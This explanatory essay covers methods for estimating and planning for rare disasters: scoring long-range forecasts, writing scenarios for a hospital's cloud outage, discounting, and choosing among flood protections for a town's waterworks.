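Open Philanthropy examined old long-range forecasts and found that most are too vague to score. Those collected by Tetlock and colleagues are an exception. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the chances of certain events over 5, 10 and 25 years, and scored the answers in 2022. The score was the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

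Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than other forecasters, with average scores of 0.034 and 0.057 respectively. They were not simply predicting proliferation more often. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of openly going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, their advantage grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. But expertise made no real difference to forecasts of changes to national borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092.

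This is evidence that some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a fair chance of success. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of answers were zero. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, a distinction that planning for rare disasters requires.

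Forecasters' scores are also unreliable when the event is very rare, because whoever gives the lowest probability scores best until the event happens. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had occurred before 2007, they would have scored worse.

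### False precision and unavoidable numbers

One objection to such estimates is that they imply more knowledge than anyone has. The superforecasters, for example, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, but nothing in their method could justify the last two digits. People can also drop the caveats when they pass an estimate on. After two committees, "perhaps 2%, but I really don't know" becomes "2%", and people start using it in further calculations.

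The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a city could spend $1 million a year to remove a danger that would cost it $1 billion, and decides not to. If it decides by expected loss, it is acting as though the yearly chance of the disaster is below 1 in 1,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that planners must use rough and disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Describing a risk only in words can also mislead. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%. Had she said only that she was an optimist, listeners might have assumed a chance a hundred times smaller.

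The reply is right, but it shows only that the city needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1 in 1,000. If the serious estimates run from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, the city should pay, and arguing over the exact figure wastes time. If they run from 1 in 50 to 1 in 50,000, the city needs a way to decide that doesn't rely on a single probability. Anyone who reports such a range should use round numbers and explain its upper and lower limits.

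### Checking someone else's estimate

If a consultant tells a city that its dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year, the city's staff can test that figure without being dam engineers.

Anyone given a consultant's estimate that a dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year should first ask whether "failing" means a collapse or something smaller, such as a jammed gate. They can then ask for the record of comparable dams and how the consultant chose them. If similar dams have failed at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the consultant should be able to explain what makes this one ten times safer. It also helps to convert the estimate to a longer period, such as 50 years, over which the chance is about 1 in 2,000. If the consultant is comfortable with the yearly figure but not the 50-year one, they have guessed at least one of them.

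If the staff reached the figure by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, they should go through the steps in pairs and ask what could cause both. An earthquake, for example, might crack the dam and block the road that the repair crew needs. They should also ask how likely the analysis is to be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw, and that the yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 100 if it does. That possibility adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, which doubles the original estimate of 1 in 100,000.

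Ord and colleagues suggest some stronger tests. The consultant's method should also predict small, common problems such as leaks, and the city can compare those predictions with its maintenance log. A second team can redo the calculation without seeing the first one, and a third can try to show how the dam could fail. If there isn't enough money for that, the city can at least ask the consultant what they would have to see at the dam next year to raise the estimate tenfold, so that the maintenance crew knows what to look for.

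## Writing scenarios and drawing plans from them

A hospital can have a good estimate of the chance of losing its computer systems and still not know what its nurses would do on the second day without them. Planners write scenarios to work that out in advance. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell produced the most famous scenarios in the early 1970s, though the usual account overstates how well the method predicted events.

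### What Shell's planners got right

Herman Kahn, an American physicist and nuclear strategist, developed scenario writing in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US military. Nobody had fought a war between nuclear powers, so he wrote stories about how one might start and unfold. He left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to companies. Shell was an early client, according to *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a history that draws on British government archives and the papers of Pierre Wack, the French economist who became Shell's best-known scenario writer.

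*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how Wack and his colleagues studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more from oil than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave some in the ground. Demand was rising fast, and there would soon be almost no spare capacity. In September 1972, the team told Shell's top managers to expect a disruption in supply and much higher prices around 1975. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973.

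Shell's planners foresaw the kind of crisis that came in 1973, and roughly why, which was a real achievement. But they expected it two years later than it came and underestimated its size. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022), a memoir by a former chief economist of Shell, gives $6.15 a barrel as the highest price in their January 1973 scenarios. A year later, the official price of Gulf oil was above $11. In the legend that grew from this work, as the management magazine strategy+business tells it, the planners used scenarios to warn Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse in oil prices and even the fall of the Soviet Union.

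Most of the company also failed to act on the warning. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were preparing for a disruption in the months after his presentation. Shell (2013) credits the scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries or deciding not to replace them, though this is the company's own figure. Jefferson reports that the same body of work also encouraged Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973, which it gave up in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably.

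Historians disagree about how much the scenarios changed Shell's strategy. Turnbull reports that Bretton Fosbrook doubts their influence and sees the method more as a product of business schools, but Turnbull finds evidence in Wack's papers that it did influence the company. Andersson (2020), in *Ghost in a Shell*, argues that Shell also used scenarios to promote a future of innovation and plentiful energy at a time when oil producers and environmentalists were talking about limits. Readers of any organisation's published scenarios should therefore ask which future the organisation wants people to believe in.

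Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, who both worked at Shell, wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". That is a fair description of the method, but it does not explain how to tell whether scenarios work.

### From a decision to four stories

The most common procedure today is to build four scenarios from two uncertainties. Peter Schwartz, a follower of Wack, popularised it in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). The following example applies the procedure to an invented hospital.

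The hospital keeps its patient records, prescriptions and test results with one cloud provider, a company that stores data and runs software in its own data centres. The contract ends in nine months, and the exercise starts from the managers' decision about whether to renew it for five years. A vaguer subject, such as "the future of hospital computing", would produce interesting stories that wouldn't help them decide. The managers can renew as before, renew but also keep a copy of essential records in the building, with paper forms for new notes, or pay a second provider to keep a complete standby system ready.

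The team then lists the *driving forces*, which could change how well each option works. These include cyberattacks, the provider's prices, laws on storing data, and how many neighbouring hospitals use the same provider. Wack called forces that are close to certain "predetermined elements". His example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, whose water is bound to reach the cities downstream within days. At the hospital, most of the staff who have ever worked on paper will retire within five years, so their retirement belongs in every scenario.

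The team picks two of the remaining forces that are both very uncertain and important to the decision: how long the worst outage will last (hours or weeks) and how far it will spread (this hospital alone or the whole region). The two should be fairly independent. "More cyberattacks" and "more outages" would make a poor pair because one largely causes the other, so two of the four combinations would be hard to imagine.

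Each combination needs a cause and a story:

- In the short local outage, an administrator's mistake locks the hospital out of its account for six hours.
- In the short regional outage, a faulty update stops the provider's service to every hospital nearby for ten hours.
- In the long local outage, an attacker with a stolen password deletes the hospital's records and backups, and rebuilding them takes three weeks.
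- In the long regional outage, an attack on the provider itself shuts its data centres for three weeks.

The stories need enough detail to reveal practical problems. In the short regional outage, the screens freeze at 7 a.m., as the night shift is handing over. A nurse looks for the emergency instructions, but they are on the staff website, which runs on the same provider. The pharmacist cannot check anyone's allergies. The hospital would normally send ambulances to a neighbouring hospital, but the screens there have frozen too. The hospital could keep printed instructions on every ward, which would cost almost nothing.

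The team then tests every option in every scenario:

| Scenario | Renew as before | Local copy and paper forms | Standby system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, this hospital | Ambulances go elsewhere | Care continues slowly | Little help, because switching takes most of a day |
| Hours, whole region | Staff treat emergencies without records | Care continues slowly | Little help, for the same reason |
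| Weeks, this hospital | Most services close | Emergency care continues, but paper notes pile up | Nearly normal care after the first day |
| Weeks, whole region | Most services close, and patients have nowhere to go | Emergency care continues, with extra patients from elsewhere | Nearly normal care, unless the second provider is overloaded |

The local copy helps in all four scenarios, so it belongs in a robust plan. The standby system helps only in the long outages and costs far more. The managers might buy the local copy now and insist on a contract term that lets them export all their data in a form another provider can use. This would make a standby system much quicker to add later.

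Larger groups need a way to stop the loudest person from deciding what goes in the table. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes a good one from workshops on American roads, railways and ports. The experts worked in groups, each with a single scenario. Each expert divided 100 points among the proposed investments and vetoed one to three that would be wasteful in that scenario. The groups then met to find the investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none.

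Finally, the team lists signs that would suggest one of the scenarios is becoming more likely. The hospital could watch for longer outages at the provider, or for neighbouring hospitals moving to the same provider. The team can use some of these signs as triggers for action.

Wack would have added a future in which nothing goes wrong. His team at Shell wrote "phantom" scenarios in which the oil disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much the company would regret preparing too soon. If the hospital has no serious outage in five years, it will have spent a little on the local copy and a lot on the standby system. Managers reluctant to spend money are also more likely to trust an exercise that includes the future they expect.

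He was also unimpressed by simple grids. One of his early exercises in France combined two uncertainties, about natural gas and government policy, and he thought it led only to obvious conclusions. The later work on what each oil producer wanted was much more useful. The hospital could similarly ask which customers the provider would reconnect first after a long outage, and whether the contract gives a hospital any priority over an online shop.

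### Working backwards

*Backcasting* starts from an outcome and works backwards to the present. John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, named the method in 1982. He thought that energy forecasts mostly extended current trends, and that governments also needed to know how to reach a future they wanted.

Suppose the hospital wants to be able to run for two weeks without its provider by the end of 2030. To be confident of that, it needs to have run without the provider for a full weekend by early 2030. Training every shift for that weekend will take about a year and requires a working local system, so the system has to be ready by the end of 2028. To build it, the hospital needs the right to export its data in a usable form. It can secure that right only when it renews the contract in nine months, so its first deadline is this year.

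A team can also work backwards from an outcome it fears. Suppose that on the third day of an outage, a hospital patient receives a drug she is allergic to because the nurse has only an old printed list. The computer that printed a new list each night broke in the spring, and nobody noticed because nobody had the job of checking the list. This method resembles the fault trees that engineers use to estimate risk, but its purpose is to find a decision that would prevent the outcome, which here is to give someone that job.

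Backcasting suits a goal that people already agree on and can reach mostly through their own decisions, especially when some steps take years. It is less useful when the outcome depends mainly on other people, because a neat path back from the goal can make the goal look more achievable than it is. The four-scenario method is better for choosing between options when the main uncertainties are outside the planners' control.

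### Assuming the plan has failed

Once a team has a draft plan, it can run a *premortem*, in which everyone assumes that the plan has failed and explains why. The American psychologist Gary Klein described the method in 2007. The leader announces, for example, that it is November 2028, the provider has been down for four days, and the local copy has been useless. Everyone spends a few minutes privately writing down reasons. Starting with the leader, they take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have heard them all. Afterwards, they decide which problems to fix and who will fix them.

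At the hospital, someone from the computer department might write that staff cannot log in to the local copy, because the login system checks their passwords with the provider. A night nurse might write that nobody on her shift has seen the paper forms. Both may have known about these problems for weeks. In an ordinary meeting, raising them would mean criticising a plan their managers like, but in a premortem everyone has been asked to find fault.

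A premortem takes about an hour, so it is worth doing for almost any important plan. It works best just before approval, while the plan is still easy to change. But participants will find only the problems they can imagine, so it helps to invite the people who would carry out the plan, including those working overnight.

The evidence for premortems is thin. In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave longer explanations for an event when they were told to treat it as certain. Longer explanations are not necessarily better, and the experiment did not test whether premortems prevent failures.

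### How the choice of scenarios biases a plan

Any bias in a set of scenarios carries over into the plans drawn from it. In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government used 15 National Planning Scenarios to draw up its Target Capabilities List, which set out what emergency services across the country should be able to do. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards it. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

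Suppose planners rank each capability by how many scenarios call for it. Gathering evidence for a criminal investigation might score 12 out of 15, while evacuating a coast before a storm would score 1. The ranking would mostly reflect the scenario writers' worries, even though it would look objective. This bias wouldn't affect every capability. For example, a hospital that can treat hundreds of injured people at once is useful after a bomb or an earthquake. A government may also have good reasons to put terrorism first, but it should then say so instead of basing its priorities on the number of scenarios.

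Mengesha and colleagues propose a remedy, which they developed for AI emergency planning. Planners first list the ways scenarios can differ, such as whether someone causes the harm on purpose. They then write at least one scenario for every combination. Three two-way distinctions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If the American planners had used "deliberate or not" as one of three such distinctions and written two scenarios for each combination, only eight of their 16 scenarios would have been about deliberate harm.

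The hospital's grid has a gap of this kind because its two axes leave out whether the outage is deliberate. Both of its long outages result from attacks. A fire at the provider's data centre could cause an equally long outage, but an attacker might also target the local copy. Adding this distinction would produce eight scenarios, including a long outage from an attack that also forces the hospital to disconnect its own computers.

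Declaring the distinctions doesn't remove bias, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Someone still chooses them. Each distinction also doubles the number of scenarios, so five require 32 and ten require 1,024, and some combinations may make no sense. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers chose the most severe, which skews the set towards disasters that may be hard to do anything about. But an outsider can much more easily spot a missing distinction in a short list than work out which scenarios nobody wrote.

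Equal numbers of scenarios also do not mean equal probabilities. The method is good for finding gaps in a plan, but setting a budget still requires some judgement about how likely and how harmful each scenario is.

### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Supporters often say that scenarios make people less overconfident. Phadnis and colleagues found only two earlier experiments that had tested the effect on confidence, with conflicting results. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker had business students estimate ranges for figures such as a company's market share. The students widened their ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests they were less sure. In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who read scenarios were more confident than those who did not. Only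 the 1996 experiment had a control group, but the business students in the 1993 experiment knew more about their subject.

Phadnis and colleagues ran three field experiments with people who plan or use freight transport for a living. They gave their views on real investments a few days before a one-day workshop and again during it. Participants changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of cases in the first workshop and 69% in the second, but the changes cancelled out. In the second workshop, for example, average confidence was 81% both times.

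How the experts' judgements changed depended on the scenario they had worked with. Of the judgements that changed in the second workshop, 63% became more favourable when the investment was useful in the expert's scenario, and 69% became less favourable when it was wasteful. This is a good reason not to show a board only one scenario, because its members may come to favour whatever suits that future. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed about 36% of their judgements, compared with about 71% overall.

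The third workshop gave the most encouraging result for planners. Its 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and more flexible ways of spending the money. After they saw several scenarios, the share of their choices going to the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. But none of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect. The researchers also could not show that flexibility was the better choice.

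Some laboratory results are more favourable. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved the students' ratings of the quality of their own decisions more than traditional planning tools did. *Overcoming strategic persistence* found that working through several scenarios helped players change strategy in a business game they could win only by doing so.

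Scenarios can also mislead people who use them to estimate probabilities. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose long-range forecasting studies were described earlier, tested this on political experts. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, reports that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, especially if it involved change. When experts considered several alternatives in turn, their probabilities could add up to well over 100%, and more detail made the error worse. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most vulnerable. There was also limited evidence that the exercise made their forecasts less accurate.

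Just after writing its stories, a team at the hospital might put the chance of a long outage from an attack at 15%, from a fire at 10% and from the provider's bankruptcy at 10%, and still give an 80% chance of no long outage. If these are the only possibilities and no two can happen together, the estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. The team can avoid much of this error by estimating the overall chance of a long outage before anyone writes a story, and then dividing it among the causes.

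### Whether companies that look ahead do better

If scenarios and similar methods lead to better decisions, companies that use them should eventually do better. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits. Phadnis and colleagues note that this could be *reverse causation*, because successful companies may have more money to spend on planning.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, compared companies' foresight work in 2008 with their performance seven years later. They surveyed large European companies about how they looked for and responded to change, and about how complex and unstable their markets were. Of 467 companies invited, 83 gave usable answers. Rohrbeck and Kum classed 36% of the companies as "vigilant", meaning that their foresight work matched their needs. By 2015, vigilant companies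 had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 12% for the whole sample. Their stock market value had grown by 75%, compared with 25%.

Rohrbeck and Kum also checked whether the best performers in 2008 were better prepared at the time. They were less prepared than the worst performers, which counts against the idea that profits pay for foresight. But this also means that some of the prepared companies started from a bad year, and companies tend to recover from bad years whatever they do. Recovery alone would not explain why they ended up above average, but good management might, since well-run companies may be better at foresight and everything else.

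The sample was also small. The researchers found profit figures for only 70 of the 83 companies and stock market values for 42, and any missing companies that had failed or been taken over could have changed the result. They compared the best and worst fifths of each industry, or roughly 14 companies at each end. They counted any difference above 15 percentage points as significant without running a statistical test, and a few companies could produce a gap of that size by chance.

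Even if the link is real, it has little bearing on scenarios or disasters. The survey covered all kinds of foresight work, including technology scouts and investments in start-ups, and the success stories were mostly about new products. Companies that did more foresight work than their markets seemed to require also performed badly, with profitability 37% below that of the vigilant companies. The study is a reason to take foresight seriously, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether to spend a week writing scenarios.

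Scenarios have clearly influenced some companies' decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that a scenario of a deregulated, globalised market convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail shops in 2001. However, companies have little reason to publicise scenario exercises that changed nothing.

### When an exercise has failed

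If all the participants prefer the same scenario, the exercise has probably turned into a forecast. This often happens when the authors write a good future, a bad one and one in between, because most people then plan for the middle. It also happens when one scenario is the company's existing strategy under a new name. One test is to ask each manager to argue for a decision that would make sense only in the scenario they like least. If they can't think of one, the authors need to rewrite that scenario.

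The other common failure is that the scenarios don't change any decisions. In 1971, Wack's team gave Shell's top managers four sensible and consistent scenarios, but the managers could not find a use for them. To check for this, the facilitator can ask participants beforehand to write down what they would decide that day, then compare those notes with what they decide afterwards.

Sometimes the original decision was right, and an exercise that doesn't change it is still useful. Participants should then record the alternatives they considered and how each one did in the scenarios. If the hospital renews its contract as before, its managers should be able to name the scenario in which that would turn out worst and explain why they accepted the risk.

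## Choosing which protection to pay for and when to act

A town that knows what a flood could do to its waterworks still has to decide how much protection to buy and when. The usual starting point is expected loss, but timing complicates the calculation because protection costs money today and may not prevent damage for decades.

### What a distant loss is worth today

Economists account for timing by *discounting*, which converts a future sum into its value today. At 3% a year, $52 million invested now would grow to $1 billion in a century, so a $1 billion loss in 100 years counts as $52 million. The calculation divides the loss by (1 + *r*)^*n*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *n* is the number of years. Over a century, the result depends heavily on the rate. The same loss counts as about $370 million at 1%, but only about $1 million at 7%.

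Some economists take the rate from markets. If private investments earn 7%, a government project that returns 3% leaves people with less than they could have had. Others build the rate from assumptions about welfare:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is the preference for having things sooner, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) gives the British government's figures as 1.5% + 1 × 2%, or 3.5%.

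The growth part is easier to defend than *δ*, since people in 2126 will probably be richer and a dollar will matter less to them. But this argument fails for the worst disasters, which could leave later generations poorer than we are. With a positive *δ*, a death in 2126 counts as less bad than a death today just because it comes later. Some economists accept a positive *δ* only as an allowance for the chance that nobody will be alive by then.

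Doubt about the right discount rate is a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. If 1% and 7% are equally likely to be right, the present value of the $1 billion loss is either $370 million or $1 million, an average of about $185 million. A single rate of 1.7%, well below the 4% midpoint, would give the same answer.

The US government has changed its guidance on discount rates and then changed it back. In 2003, OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to use both 7% and 3% when assessing regulations. In 2023 it switched to 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that OMB withdrew the change in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. That April, OMB's director also restored the 1992 guidance for federal programmes, which has a default rate of 7%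 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The rates OMB published in March 2026 are for other purposes, such as lease-or-buy decisions, and do not apply to benefit-cost analysis of public investment (OMB, 2026).

The consultancy Michael Baker International (2026) has told applicants for disaster-mitigation grants that the discount rate is back at 7%, so their projects will need stronger and more immediate benefits. A flood wall that prevents an expected $1 million of damage a year for 50 years is worth about $26 million at 3% and $14 million at 7%. If the wall costs $20 million, its benefits exceed its cost only at 3%.

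Supporters of the 2% discount rate argue that it protects future generations, and EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* claims wide expert backing for it. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, agreed there was a case for going below 7%. But he thought the draft's 1.7% was falsely precise and relied partly on years when monetary policy had held interest rates down. He preferred 3%, with 2% and 4 or 5% as alternatives. That range seems sensible, and a planner can test a decision at 2% and 5% to see whether the choice of rate changes it.

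The discount rate matters less for a disaster that could strike at any time. A permanent 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million a year, starting now. Those losses are together worth $1 billion today at a 1% rate and about $143 million at 7%, a sevenfold difference. For the loss a century away, the difference is more than 300-fold.

### Three levels of protection for one town

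Suppose the town's waterworks stand beside a river. The town can do nothing, buy basic protection (raised electrical equipment and removable barriers), or build a full flood wall. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of protection and damage over the next 20 years, in millions of dollars after discounting.

| Option | No flood | Moderate flood | Severe flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
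| Basic protection | 20 | 50 | 400 |
| Full protection | 100 | 110 | 150 |

If there is an 8% chance of a moderate flood and a 2% chance of a severe one, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.08 × 100 + 0.02 × 1,000, or $28 million. The next table shows the expected cost of each option at these odds, then with the chance of a severe flood raised to 4%. The last column gives each option's largest *regret*, the most it could cost above the best option in hindsight. In a severe flood, for example, doing nothing costs 1,000 and the wall costs 150, so the regret for doing nothing is 850.

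| Option | Expected cost, 2% chance of severe flood | Expected cost, 4% chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 28 | 48 | 850 |
| Basic protection | 30 | 38 | 250 |
| Full protection | 102 | 103 | 100 |

An error of two percentage points reverses the order of the first two options, and few people can estimate the chance of a rare flood that precisely. Finding the probabilities at which the best option changes is more useful. With the chance of a moderate flood fixed at 8%, basic protection has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of a severe flood is between about 2.3% and 24%.

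Even at 2%, the town might reasonably choose basic protection. It costs $2 million more on average but cuts the worst loss from $1 billion to $400 million, which is cheap insurance for a town that couldn't afford to lose $1 billion.

Planners who distrust all the odds can choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the wall. But this rule picks the wall whether the chance of a severe flood is 20% or one in a million, even though the wall is too expensive for a town that thinks the chance is a few per cent. The result also depends heavily on which floods the planners list. If they left out the severe flood, the rule would pick basic protection.

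### Disasters with no obvious upper limit

The table stops at a loss of $1 billion, but one can always imagine a worse flood. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 billion, and so on. Each line adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the loss only tripled at each step, the lines would add $10 million, $3 million, $0.9 million and so on, and the total would settle at about $14 million. Both patterns have a *fat tail*, meaning that the chance of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially, so a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss unlimited.

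In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the expected benefit of preventing warming might be infinite. His argument, the "dismal theorem", combines two premises. First, nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and a short record cannot rule out extreme warming, so the estimate has a fat tail. Second, an extra dollar matters more to people who have less, and in the formula economists commonly use, its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the expected benefit is infinite, society should apparently give up nearly everything to prevent warming.

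The first part is hard to check against data. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compared two curves that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming by the end of the century. The thin-tailed curve gives a 0.0045% chance of 20°C or more, while the fat-tailed one gives 1.7%, almost 400 times as much. He knew of no data that could show which curve was right.

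He objects mainly to the second part, because losing everything would be terrible but not infinitely bad. Once he limits the value of an extra dollar, the case for spending nearly everything disappears. With some limits, the thin-tailed curve even justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, makes a similar objection using the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the usual formula, we should pay that much however small the chance of a collision. He also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. The worst outcomes have no bearing on which measure to buy if no available measure could stop them.

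Weitzman had already put a limit of this kind in his model, based on the value people place on avoiding death. In one of his examples, a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe still justified giving up about 83% of consumption. The limit keeps the result from being infinite, but nobody knows where to set it. Weitzman admitted that he did not know how much more caution his theorem implied.

The theorem shows that a calculation that leaves out the worst cases can be badly wrong, though the critics are right that it is not a guide to spending. Nordhaus suggests a practical test, which he illustrates with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first work out the best rule for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then work it out again after adding those with a 0.1% chance, and again with 0.01%. If the best rule soon stops changing, they can safely ignore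 anything rarer.

The town could also include the collapse of an upstream dam in its comparison. If neither the barriers nor the wall would withstand the water, the collapse adds the same amount to all three options and doesn't affect the choice. The risk of collapse may still justify spending money on the dam.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Philosophers discuss a more general version of this problem. If there is no limit to how much a harm can count, even a tiny chance of a large enough harm outweighs any ordinary benefit, so anyone who can describe a big enough catastrophe could demand the whole budget.

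*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why this is hard to avoid. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then to swap that for a slightly lower chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in 10^21. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must do one of three unpleasant things: let a tiny chance of something vast outweigh any certain good, let a tiny increase in risk rule out a gain of any size, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

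Philosophers disagree about whether to accept long shots. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, would accept them because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Tarsney (2026) argues that reasonable people can hold a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but that the most sweeping positions on either side are irrational.

Governments can often avoid this dispute. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if it counts only people alive today. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's figures, they estimate a chance of at least 17% that one of these will kill 5 billion or more people over the next century. By these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

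Those figures are much higher than the superforecasters' estimates from the 2022 tournament, but the argument could still hold with smaller ones. A programme that lowered every American's chance of death by 1 in 100,000 would save about 3,400 lives on average, which would be worth $34 billion at $10 million a life. It is harder to show that a particular programme would lower the risk by that much. A proposal should therefore state both the chance of disaster and how much the money would reduce it. If the claimed reduction is one in a trillion, nobody can tell whether the measure would reduce the risk or slightly increase it.

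Each protection a society pays for also makes the next one harder to afford. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe that would be worth averting on its own. If five measures would each be worth buying for a quarter of national income, the country still could not buy them all. The town should likewise compare the flood wall with its other needs, such as a new fire station, before deciding on either.

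### Testing plans in many futures

*Robust decision making* is a way to choose a plan without first agreeing on a forecast. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the method, developed at RAND, in four steps:

1. The people responsible agree on their goals, the options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each plan hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time.
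3. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure.
4. Everyone weighs up possible improvements, revises the plan and repeats the process until they are satisfied.

In 2007, RAND used the method with a water agency in Southern California, whose 25-year plan had left out climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as failing if costs, including the cost of water shortages, were at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them. Costs were high mainly when three conditions occurred together: there was at least 10% less rain and snow, less water soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

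The plan failed in only about 30 futures if the agency kept the same early projects but checked supply and demand every five years and took further action when the gap between them passed a set level. Doing more recycling and storing more water for dry years from the start reduced this to 25. The agency chose that version because other improvements, which would have removed almost all the remaining failures, were harder to carry out.

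As with any set of scenarios, these counts depend on which futures the analysts chose, and they are not probabilities. If the analysts had tested only small changes in rainfall, the original plan would have looked much safer.

The method can also show that a dispute depends on one assumption. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. When Congress considered renewing the guarantee in 2007, two government bodies estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that, without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied that assumption and 16 others, and found that the guarantee saved money in most of the plausible range. Congress renewed it. Lempert and colleagues, judging their own work, say their analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

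The town can do a simple version on a spreadsheet. Suppose serious estimates of the chance of a severe flood range from 0.5% to 10%. Across that range, the expected cost of basic protection is at most about $11 million above that of the cheapest option. The gap can reach $48 million for doing nothing and is always at least $45 million for the wall, so basic protection is the robust choice. If an engineer could make a good case for a 30% chance, the wall would be worth reconsidering.

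### Acting now and leaving the rest for later

The town may still need the wall one day, so it should decide in advance what would make it start building. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, describe a way to do this that originated in Dutch water planning.

Planners first work out when each measure will stop being good enough, a point they call its *adaptation tipping point*. Suppose the town's barriers will work until a hundred-year flood is 40 centimetres higher than it is today. Next, planners draw a map of possible routes, like a metro map, showing where they could switch from one measure to another. At 40 centimetres, the town could switch to the wall or move the waterworks uphill.

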